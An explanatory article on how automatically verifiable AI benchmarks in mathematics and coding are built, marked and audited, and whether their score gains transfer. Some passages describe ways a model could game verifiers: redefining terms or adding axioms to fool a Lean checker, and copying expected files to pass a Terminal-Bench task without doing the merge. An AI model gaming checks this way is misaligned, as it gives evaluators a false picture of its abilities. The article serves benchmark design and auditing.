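# Automatically verifiable AI benchmarks and whether their gains transfer to general ability

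## What is an automatically verifiable benchmark, and what would it mean for its gains to transfer?

An automatically verifiable benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a program can mark an AI model's answers right or wrong, without a human judging each one. The tasks may be arithmetic problems with a known answer, programming exercises that come with tests, theorems to prove in a language a computer can check, or questions of fact with a short reference answer. Developers quote scores on these benchmarks when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare training methods. The benchmarks are appealing mainly because a program can mark thousands of answers cheaply, apply one standard to every model, and let outsiders repeat the measurement.

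If a model's score on a set of mathematics problems rises from 60% to 80%, the marking program accepts more of its answers to those problems. The model may also have become better at mathematics, at reasoning about other subjects, or at work that somebody would pay for, but the score alone doesn't establish any of these.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of tasks, a harness, a verifier and a rule for averaging scores. The harness is the software that prompts the model, gives it any tools it may use, extracts its answer and runs the verifier, the procedure that marks the answer.

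Suppose a benchmark includes this problem: "A shop packs pencils in boxes of 12. Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pencils. How many does she have left?" The benchmark's data file stores this text with a target answer, 39. The harness adds instructions to the text and sends it to the model. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, has ready-made versions of more than 200 benchmarks. Its documentation includes a typical set of instructions for mathematics, which are to solve the problem and end with a line that starts with "ANSWER:". The model writes out its working (4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 9 = 39) and ends with "ANSWER: 39". The harness extracts "39" from that line, the verifier compares it with the target, and the problem scores 1.

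Small choices in this chain can change the score. If the model does the arithmetic correctly but omits the final line, the example scorer in Inspect records that there was no answer and marks the reply incorrect. *Tülu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, instead takes the last number in the reply as the answer to problems of this kind. That rule works without an "ANSWER:" line, but it would fail a model that wrote "She has 39 pencils left, enough to fill 3 boxes", because the last number there is 3.

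The harness matters even more for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades them, from the agent harness, which lets the model call tools and see the results. An agent's score therefore measures the model and its agent harness together.

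The usual score is the share of problems marked right, but if a benchmark has subsections, evaluators may score each one separately and then average those scores. Suppose a model solves 81 of 90 algebra problems and 4 of 10 geometry problems. Its score is 85% if every problem counts equally and 65% if the two subjects do. Both figures correctly summarize the same replies, so a comparison between models needs to use the same rule for each model.

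### How a program decides that an answer is right

Verifiers differ in how much they interpret answers. Exact comparison involves no interpretation and only checks whether the extracted text matches the target. This works for multiple-choice letters and whole numbers but can reject correct fractions, since "1/2" and "0.5" are different strings for the same number. Mathematics verifiers therefore rewrite answers in a standard form before comparing them, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal.

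Comparing a computer program with a reference solution is an unreliable way to mark it, because many different programs do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for running the code instead. A unit test feeds the program a chosen input and checks the output, and a solution counts as correct if it passes every test. The marking is mechanical, but it covers only the inputs that the test author thought of. Agent benchmarks similarly check the state that the agent leaves behind. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the agent's closing message may say that the flight is booked, but the verifier checks whether the reservation is in the database.

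A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, so an accepted proof establishes its statement for all the inputs it covers, not only for a sample of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that somebody still has to make sure the formal statement expresses the intended problem, because the checker certifies only that the proof establishes that statement.

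Further along the scale, a language model compares the reply with a reference answer and decides whether they agree. Inspect's example for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, uses this method because a correct reply can be worded in many ways. However, the grading model can misread an answer, and its verdict may change from one run to the next. One of Inspect's built-in graders has the model under evaluation grade its own replies unless the evaluator specifies another model.

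Some measurements rely on judgement without a reference. A person may compare two essays and choose the better one, or a language model may score a business report against a list of criteria. Reward models, which developers train on human preferences, also score a whole response without a reference answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It uses "automated evaluation" for any scoring without direct human judgement of individual items, including a model's grading of essays by criteria. "Automatically verifiable" is narrower because it requires something fixed in advance, such as an answer, a test suite or a formal statement, against which a reply can be marked wrong.

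Any verifier can mark a wrong answer right, which is a false pass, or mark a right answer wrong, which is a false fail. Gupta and Joshi use the statistical terms, false positive and false negative. The pencil reply that ended with "3 boxes" was a false fail. A program that returns the correct output for every tested input but crashes on others is a false pass.

Both definitions depend on what the designer meant by "right". A model may reach 39 through two mistakes that cancel. Gupta and Joshi count marking that reply right as a false positive if the benchmark is supposed to measure valid reasoning, but it is no error if the benchmark is supposed to measure only correct final answers. Anthropic describes an opposite case, a flight-booking task on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and served the customer better than the expected solution would have, but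 the benchmark marked it as a failure.

The effect of these errors on a score is simple to work out if they depend only on whether the answer is correct. Let *a* be the true share of correct answers, *p* the share of wrong answers that pass, and *f* the share of right answers that fail. The reported score is then

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*p* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *f*)*a*.

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers (*p* = 0.05) and rejects 10% of correct ones (*f* = 0.10). A model that solves 60% of the problems then scores 56%, and one that solves 70% scores 64.5%, so a gain of 10 points is measured as 8.5. This is fairly harmless because the models stay in the same order. Error rates that differ between models are a bigger problem. If the 60% model merely learns the expected answer format, so that *f* falls to zero, its score rises from 56% to 62% although it solves no additional problems.

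### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Evaluators therefore sample several answers to each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is marked correct, so pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt.

The obvious way to estimate pass@5 is to draw five answers and see whether any passes. This gives only a 0 or a 1 for each problem, and the result jumps about between runs. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, *n*, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate

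pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* answers that contain no passing answer. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one. The benchmark's score is the mean of this quantity over its problems.

Suppose a model answers a problem 10 times and 3 answers pass. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. Using the observed success rate of 0.3 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives about 0.832, but this method's results are too low on average over many repetitions. The formula's curve flattens as the success rate rises, so overestimating the rate raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

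A high pass@k can be misleading. Chen and colleagues note that it describes the best of *k* answers when an oracle who already knows the tests does the choosing. A programmer with a good test suite can do roughly the same by discarding failures until something works, but someone who asks for legal advice and receives 100 different answers has no such way to choose. False passes also become more likely as *k* grows. If each wrong answer had an independent 5% chance of passing, a model that could never solve the problem would still have a pass@100 above 99%.

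Where reliability matters, Anthropic recommends pass^k, a stricter measure that gives the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3).

### The verifier as a training reward

A procedure that marks answers automatically can also train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem several times, the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) contrasts this with training against models of human preference. Much of RLVR's appeal is that once the answer key or test suite exists, scoring another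 attempt takes almost no extra effort. But RLVR also brings the training target very close to the benchmark. *Tülu 3*, which introduced the term RLVR, rewarded correct answers to training problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), as well as replies that obeyed constraints a program can check. It then reported scores on the test problems of GSM8K and MATH and on IFEval, a benchmark of such constraints. The GSM8K and MATH test questions were separate from the training questions, but they came from the same collections and called for the same kind of answer. The developers also chose the final version of their smaller model by its results on MATH and IFEval. To limit the problem, *Tülu 3* set aside a group of "unseen" benchmarks that were used only to evaluate finished models.

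### Three claims about a rising score

People draw at least three conclusions from a gain on a verifiable benchmark. Each concerns a different set of tasks, and evidence for one may not show whether the others are true.

**Near transfer** is improvement on new problems of the same kind. A model that has improved at the pencil problem should also handle versions with eggs in cartons, different numbers or an extra step. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes this idea precise by distinguishing benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the larger population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. For a score of 70% on 200 questions, the usual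 standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±6 points. A difference between two models may therefore be reliable for the fixed questions but not for the larger population.

However, statistics alone cannot establish the claim, because the calculation treats the benchmark's questions as representative of questions the model has not seen. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in the training data, breaks that assumption. A model that has memorised 200 answers will get a misleading score with a narrow confidence interval. Good evidence for near transfer comes from new problems written to the same specification and kept out of the model's training data.

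**Far transfer** is improvement in a different domain or on open-ended work, as when training on arithmetic makes a model better at diagnosing a fault in a circuit or organising an argument. Measuring it requires tests from the other domain, not new arithmetic problems. A newer model may beat an older one at both mathematics and law because it had more data, a larger network or separate training in each subject. To attribute the gain in law to the mathematics training, a researcher needs to compare the same model before and after that training, with everything else held constant, and should look for losses as well as gains.

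The third claim is that the model has become more useful **in real work**. Far transfer does not guarantee this and is not always necessary for it. A company whose work closely resembles the benchmark could benefit from a narrow improvement, while a model that scores better in many subjects might still do the job badly. In a real shop, the pencil problem does not come with all its numbers and one correct answer. The stock records may be wrong, and part of the job is to notice that. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term external validity for whether results under test conditions carry over to real conditions. It also warns that automating marking can steer evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score easily and away from the ones they care about.

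Research reports are a good example of what such a selection leaves out. Anthropic observes that whether a report is comprehensive depends on its purpose. A market survey and the review before a company takeover have different standards. A benchmark can check whether the report states last quarter's revenue correctly, but it cannot use an answer key to check whether the report helped somebody make a decision. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that cannot meet every evaluation objective. Evidence about usefulness has to come from actual work, such as whether the people who receive the output accept it, how much they must correct, and how much time or money they save after checking it.

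## How are mathematics benchmarks built and marked?

Most mathematics benchmarks mark only the final answer. This takes little effort, but the marking program has to find the answer in a page of working and recognise it in whatever form the model wrote it. Formal benchmarks avoid both problems by requiring a proof that a computer can check line by line. For proofs in ordinary language, evaluators still rely on human readers or other models.

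### From a page of working to a mark

MATH, a collection of school competition problems, is a simple example of final-answer marking. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave every reference answer a fixed place and style. One problem asks how many different pairs Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. One pair is all yellow and six are of mixed colours, so the answer is 7. The reference solution puts this number inside a "boxed" command, which draws a frame around it in the typesetting language LaTeX. The model must box its answer too, and the verifier extracts whatever is in the box.

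Next, the verifier normalises the answer, or rewrites it in a standard notation. The rules for MATH ignore spaces and units, treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and allow the factors of a polynomial in any order. The verifier then marks the answer by comparing text. These rules cover most differences in notation but do very little algebra. For example, the answer to another MATH problem is (1 − √2)/2. If a model writes 1/2 − √2/2, which is the same number, a verifier with only these rules would mark it wrong because none of them turns one expression into the other.

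Algebra software can handle such cases. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a parser that converts LaTeX answers into expressions for SymPy, a Python algebra library. SymPy then tests whether the model's expression equals the reference. One way is to subtract one from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. Software can also compare values numerically. Both expressions above come to about −0.2071, and for formulas with variables the verifier can substitute several random numbers. The tolerance has to be tight, because 22/7 differs from π by only 0.04%.

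A grading model can mark the remaining answers. In the 2025 version of MathArena, a Google model judged every answer alongside the parser, and people inspected the cases where the two disagreed. These were fewer than 1% of answers, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). As the problems became harder, the parser needed more manual repairs, and in August 2026 the team replaced it with a grading model. On answers from earlier editions, the new judge agreed with the established mark 99.65% of the time. The remaining disagreements matter only when two models have nearly equal scores.

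FrontierMath, a set of expert-written problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids most of this parsing. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often as an integer or a SymPy expression, so the harness receives a mathematical object instead of a sentence.

None of these methods checks the working, so they would pass a model that got the right answer, 7, by adding the number of colours (4) to the number of yellow marbles (3). In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) labelled solutions by their final answers and found that some reached the right number through flawed reasoning. This is especially likely when the answer is a small whole number, which is easy to reach by accident.

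### From school word problems to contests

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, with roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Contractors wrote the problems, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) explains that other contractors then solved them. A problem entered the set only if the two answers matched. After these checks, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors. When a model scores in the high nineties, many of its remaining "mistakes" may therefore be faults in the problems.

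MATH is larger and harder, with 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems from American school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to six university students. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) solved 18. The medallist missed the other two because of arithmetic slips, so those answers gave no sign of an error in the answer key. But 20 problems are a weak check on 5,000, since finding no errors in a random sample of 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

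MATH and GSM8K both looked likely to stay difficult for language models. In 2021, models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, on existing trends, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would need new algorithms. Cobbe and colleagues similarly estimated that reaching 80% on GSM8K would take 10¹⁶ parameters. But by 2025, Balunovic and colleagues described both sets as largely saturated, and attributed a sharp improvement on newer contests to models that reason at length before answering.

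Evaluators then turned to harder contests, especially the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its two papers give 30 problems a year, already vetted by the organisers. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to extract and a blind guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. But the problems and solutions go online soon after the contest. Balunovic and colleagues compared models with human contestants on the 2024 and 2025 papers. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 paper than expected from this comparison, which suggests contamination.

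MathArena tested models within hours or days of a new contest to limit the chance that they had already seen the problems. Its 2025 edition included 162 problems from seven sources, among them AIME, three university-run tournaments and the IMO. The team chose contests that were reputable and still difficult, and checked each problem by hand for copying errors. Even so, a search found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 already existed online in a similar form, although most of them were easy and had little effect on the results.

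Small contests also give imprecise scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average, 91.3%, on the four contests with numerical answers, which had 130 problems in total. Balunovic and colleagues give this score a 95% interval of ±2.4 points, but their calculation treats four attempts at each problem as four independent observations. If a model usually gets the same result each time it tries a problem, the repeated attempts add little information about how it would do on new problems. In the extreme case where all four attempts always have the same result, the interval doubles to about ±4.9 points, wide enough to include the scores of the next several models on the leaderboard.

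By 2026 the contests had become too easy for AI models. For this reason, and because of concerns about contamination, Dekoninck and colleagues retired all of MathArena's competition sets, including AIME 2026, and replaced them with questions from new research papers. For ArXivMath, the final-answer set, a language model first screens abstracts and discards about 95% of the papers. It then extracts a question and its answer from the full text of each remaining paper, and checks that the answer is unique and that the question doesn't reveal it. A person reviews the remaining questions. Each monthly edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work, and the team retires it after three months. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had resolved an open problem.

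### FrontierMath and its errors

To limit contamination, Epoch AI commissioned new problems for FrontierMath and kept almost all of them unpublished. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), more than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first version in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Its three tiers contained 300 problems, from hard undergraduate exercises to questions that a new doctoral student might explore. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote these, typically spending weeks on a small research project and then turning the result into a question that a program could mark.

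That last step shapes the problems. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who contributed to Tier 4 recalls that the answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. Nobody could guess such a number by luck, but a model can find it without a proof by computing small cases, spotting a pattern and assuming that it continues. When Tier 4 appeared, models had solved three of its problems, and 量子位 reports that those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues more generally that a problem's final answer does not test reasoning just because the problem is difficult.

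Having experts write the problems also did not ensure a correct answer key. Early on, *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out a nonsensical formula in the statement of a public sample problem, and the problem's author confirmed the error. In 2026 OpenAI, which funds FrontierMath and has access to part of it, found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI began a review in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspect problems and mathematicians then examined them. In May, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

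The final count was higher, at 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. The current set has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Some errors may remain, particularly where the screening models made the same mistake as the problem's author.

These errors make the older scores harder to interpret, because a problem with a wrong answer key looks the same in the results as a hard problem. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 original problems needed correction or removal. If all 19 had rejected correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Before the corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the tier, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the agent system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) solved 23 of 48 problems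 (48%). On the corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The later models are surely better, but these totals don't show how much of the rise came from the corrections.

Epoch AI had suggested that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. In September 2026, 14 months after the tier's release, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Each Tier 4 problem has now been solved by at least one model in at least one attempt, which is a weaker standard than one model solving them all in a single run.

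### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal benchmark states a theorem in a language such as Lean, and the model has to write the proof in the same language. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, then accepts or rejects it. Among the early sets, miniF2F uses school olympiad problems, and PutnamBench uses problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. Newer sets use research mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues' ArXivLean takes its theorems from recent papers, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026.

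Lucky guesses and flawed derivations cannot pass this test, but a model could still cheat a program that only ran Lean on the submitted file. It could change a definition to make the theorem easy, or add the conclusion as an axiom. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore uses Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compiles the benchmark's own statement and the model's submission separately, confirms that the submission proves the identical statement from permitted axioms, and replays the proof through the kernel. Evaluators still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI expects that Lean has some bugs but that false passes will be extremely rare.

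Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem matches the original problem, and a single wrong condition can break the match. Suppose a problem concerns a number *x* greater than 3, and the translator adds a condition that *x* is less than 2. No number satisfies both, so any conclusion follows, and Lean will correctly accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original problem. If the translator instead omits a necessary condition, the theorem may become false. No model could then solve it in an ordinary formal benchmark, but in FrontierMath Erdős, which accepts either a proof or a disproof, a model could get credit for a trivial counterexample.

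People guard against this by reading the statements. Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains, and used AI to translate the other 18. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who selected the problems, then compared each AI translation with the original.

Formalising a proof also adds difficulty to these benchmarks that has little to do with finding the proof's idea. In an 18-page paper, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A failure on a formal benchmark may therefore mean that the model found no proof, or that it ran out of time or money while formalising one. Dekoninck and colleagues reduce this problem in ArXivLean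 by keeping only theorems whose proofs a person could reasonably formalise. They report that models score near zero without this selection.

### Proofs that people or models mark

Marking contest proofs written in ordinary language requires a reader. For the IMO in July 2025, Balunovic and colleagues had to write their own marking scheme, because contests typically don't publish theirs. Two judges independently marked each anonymised solution out of 7 and explained their marks. GPT-5 came first with 16 of 42 points, or 38%, three points short of a bronze medal. It scored 91.3% on contests with numerical answers, but the IMO's problems are also harder, so the difference doesn't come from the marking alone. The judges also found faults that checking against an answer key would have missed, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro citing theorems that do not exist.

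This result is now out of date. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models perform well on olympiad proofs, and have retired their proof contests along with the others. The official juries of two university contests in late 2025 marked the models' solutions.

Research proofs are slower to mark. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences described how the second batch of First Proof, a test with ten research problems, was marked. Two or three referees read the answers to each problem without knowing which AI system had written them, and gave each answer one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. They also separated mathematical mistakes from poor citation. Marking with an answer key wouldn't separate the two, but marking ten problems this way required a team of specialists.

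Models can mark proofs more cheaply than people, but they may favour their own style of proof. The BrokenArXiv test by Dekoninck and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty. It gives a model a false statement from the research literature, such as a conjecture that a new paper has refuted, and tells it to attempt a proof. Since any claimed proof must be wrong, the grading model only has to decide whether the reply claims one, admits failure or identifies the statement as false. The grading model agreed with a human marker on 95 of 100 replies, and the human was wrong in three of the other five. In 168 replies to the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false in 77 replies and said it could not prove it in the rest. This is good evidence that the model is honest about failed proofs, but not that it can find correct ones.

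### Scores in late 2026, and what a contest can still show

By late 2026, GSM8K, MATH, AIME and FrontierMath Tier 4 no longer distinguished the leading models from one another, and ArXivMath was close to that point. Scores could still rise on benchmarks that require a formal proof.

| Benchmark | A pass requires | Best score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | exact final answer | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% | 量子位 |
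| ArXivMath, October 2026 | equivalent final answer | GPT-6.1 Sol, 90.4% | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| ArXivLean, September 2026 | Lean proof | Claude Opus 5.5, 47.2% | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| FrontierMath Erdős, first runs | Lean proof or disproof of an open conjecture | GPT-6 Astra, 3% | Epoch AI |

The 3% in the last row represents two results that no mathematician had been able to reach. The score depends heavily on the budget, which was one attempt per problem with at most $300 and 72 hours. When Epoch AI made further attempts with more money and different agent set-ups, Astra's total rose to 5 of the 68, at a cost of over $220,000. In under three months, by 29 October 2026, someone had solved 17 of the 68, with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

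Open problems make good tests because no solution can be in the training data until somebody finds one. Solutions to some can be checked without Lean. In a separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a program checks whether a proposed construction has the required properties, and a mathematician confirms any success. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Other models then solved the same problem in Epoch AI's own harness. However, the choice of problems is narrow. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that finding concrete constructions is only part of research, and may suit AI unusually well.

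A high contest score is almost no help in judging which leading model is better at mathematics. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a single mistake or an error in extracting an answer can reverse the order of two models near the top. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails many AIME problems in 2026 is either well behind the leaders or running in a broken harness. Dekoninck and colleagues found that prompts, tool limits and failed requests can all change scores substantially. A familiar contest is a cheap way to detect such faults before running an expensive benchmark.

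Contest results can also be used to compare models on cost when their accuracy is nearly equal. In MathArena's 2025 results, xAI's Grok 4 averaged 90.4% and cost $7.56 to run through one contest, while its cheaper version, Grok 4 Fast, averaged 90.6% and cost $0.18.

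## How are coding benchmarks built and marked?

Most coding benchmarks mark a program by running it against tests. Markers don't have to find an answer in a page of working, as they do in mathematics, but the score depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Wrong programs pass if the tests check too little, and working programs fail if the tests check details that the task description doesn't include. Audits of the best-known coding benchmarks have found both faults, sometimes in a large share of the tasks.

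### Short functions

Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval in 2021 to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. It has 164 Python problems, which the team wrote by hand because solutions to existing exercises were already online. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. For example, one function has to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Python counts positions from 0, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 5 + 7 = 12. The benchmark's software runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can't do damage. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

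HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per problem on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764 with a tool called EvalPlus. EvalPlus gives ChatGPT the reference solution and has it generate about 30 inputs that might expose mistakes. A program then generates up to a thousand more by altering these, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus treats the reference solution's output for each input as the correct one.

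One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then put them in a Python set, which does not preserve order. The program passed the original tests because the common elements in those lists happened to come out of the set in order, but it failed when both lists contained 6, 8 and 1.

With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% (145 problems) to 76.2% (125 problems). The original tests had therefore missed 20 of the 39 programs that the larger set identified as wrong. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the larger set.

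The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also built a reduced set with about 16 tests per problem, partly by keeping tests that had caught other models' mistakes. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this set, close to its score on the full set. The team also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. EvalPlus would have marked correct programs wrong if it had relied on that solution, so the team rewrote and retested all the reference solutions.

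These scores are now out of date, but the problems are still useful for testing weaker models. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of the first stage of training, uses both HumanEval and the EvalPlus tests.

### Contest problems with dates

HumanEval's problems have been public since 2021, so a newer model may have trained on them. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by collecting new problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recording when each one was published. An evaluator can then test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. The 2024 version had 511 problems from one year of contests.

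The dates also help detect contamination. DeepSeek's model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, GPT-4o on those published after October 2023, and Mistral's Codestral on those published after January 2024. Because all the models faced the same problems, harder problems would explain three drops at different dates less easily than they would explain a single drop.

LiveCodeBench has about 17 tests per problem. AtCoder publishes its contest tests, but LeetCode doesn't, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. They left out problems with several correct answers because the verifier compares outputs with a single expected result. New problems can still have weak tests. *Every benchmark is broken*, a LessWrong essay, quotes the team behind a successor, LiveCodeBench Pro, criticising LiveCodeBench for weak tests that let wrong programs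 pass. The essay reports the same fault in LiveCodeBench Pro's public tests.

### Marking the final state of a machine

Terminal-Bench tests agents on work at a command line, such as configuring a network, analysing data or building the Linux kernel from source code. Each task comes with a container, an isolated copy of a computer system with the necessary files and programs. The agent reads an instruction and types commands until it stops or runs out of time. Terminal-Bench's *Tasks* explains that the harness copies the tests into the container only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read them. The tests then check the container's final state.

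This lets an agent use any method that produces the right result, which is both an advantage and a weakness. In a task called fix-git, someone has lost changes to a website in a part of the project's history that no longer belongs to any branch. The agent has to find the changes and merge them back. The tests compare the website's files with the expected versions, but *Every benchmark is broken* points out that copies of those versions were in another folder that the agent could open. An agent could copy them across and pass without merging anything. That might satisfy someone who only wanted the website back, but it wouldn't test whether the agent can use version control.

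The essay's author found this case by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the tests for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model gave low ratings to 15. The author judged two of those ratings mistaken and lacked the expertise to assess three others. At least ten tasks had real gaps in their tests, although the benchmark's team had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task.

In a larger audit, *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re also looked for unfairly hard tasks, and found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. According to the release notes from Terminal-Bench (2026), nine tasks depended on online resources that had since changed, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. One asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests expected the dialect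 of a different system, Spark.

Version 2.1 fixed these faults in May 2026, and scores rose by up to 12 points. The faults had made most agents look weaker but hardly affected the order of the 19 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order).

The Terminal-Bench team now maintains its benchmark like software. Version 3.0 introduced a new set of 74 tasks in July 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, and version 4.0 cut the set to 66 in August. The team removed two of the eight discarded tasks because they were saturated, which it defines as every model of the latest generation solving them in all five attempts. It also gave every task an eight-hour limit, so that slow agents rarely run out of time. Evaluators must run the agents again when the first digit of the version number changes, but only need to re-mark the old runs when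 the second digit changes.

### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test

HumanEval and LiveCodeBench test whether a model can write a short new program, but programmers spend much of their work changing large programs that other people wrote. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from such changes. They used GitHub, a website where developers store each project's files and history of changes in a repository. A user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an issue. A developer can then propose a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

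SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. A pull request became a candidate only if maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's tests. Each candidate's new tests were run on the repository as it stood before the developer's fix, then again with the fix applied. Candidates were kept only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second, which left 2,294 tasks.

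One of them comes from SymPy, the Python algebra library. A user reported that a function called `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The model under evaluation receives the text of this report and the repository from before the fix, and it has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. It sees neither the developer's solution (the "gold patch") nor the tests that will mark its work. The harness applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests:

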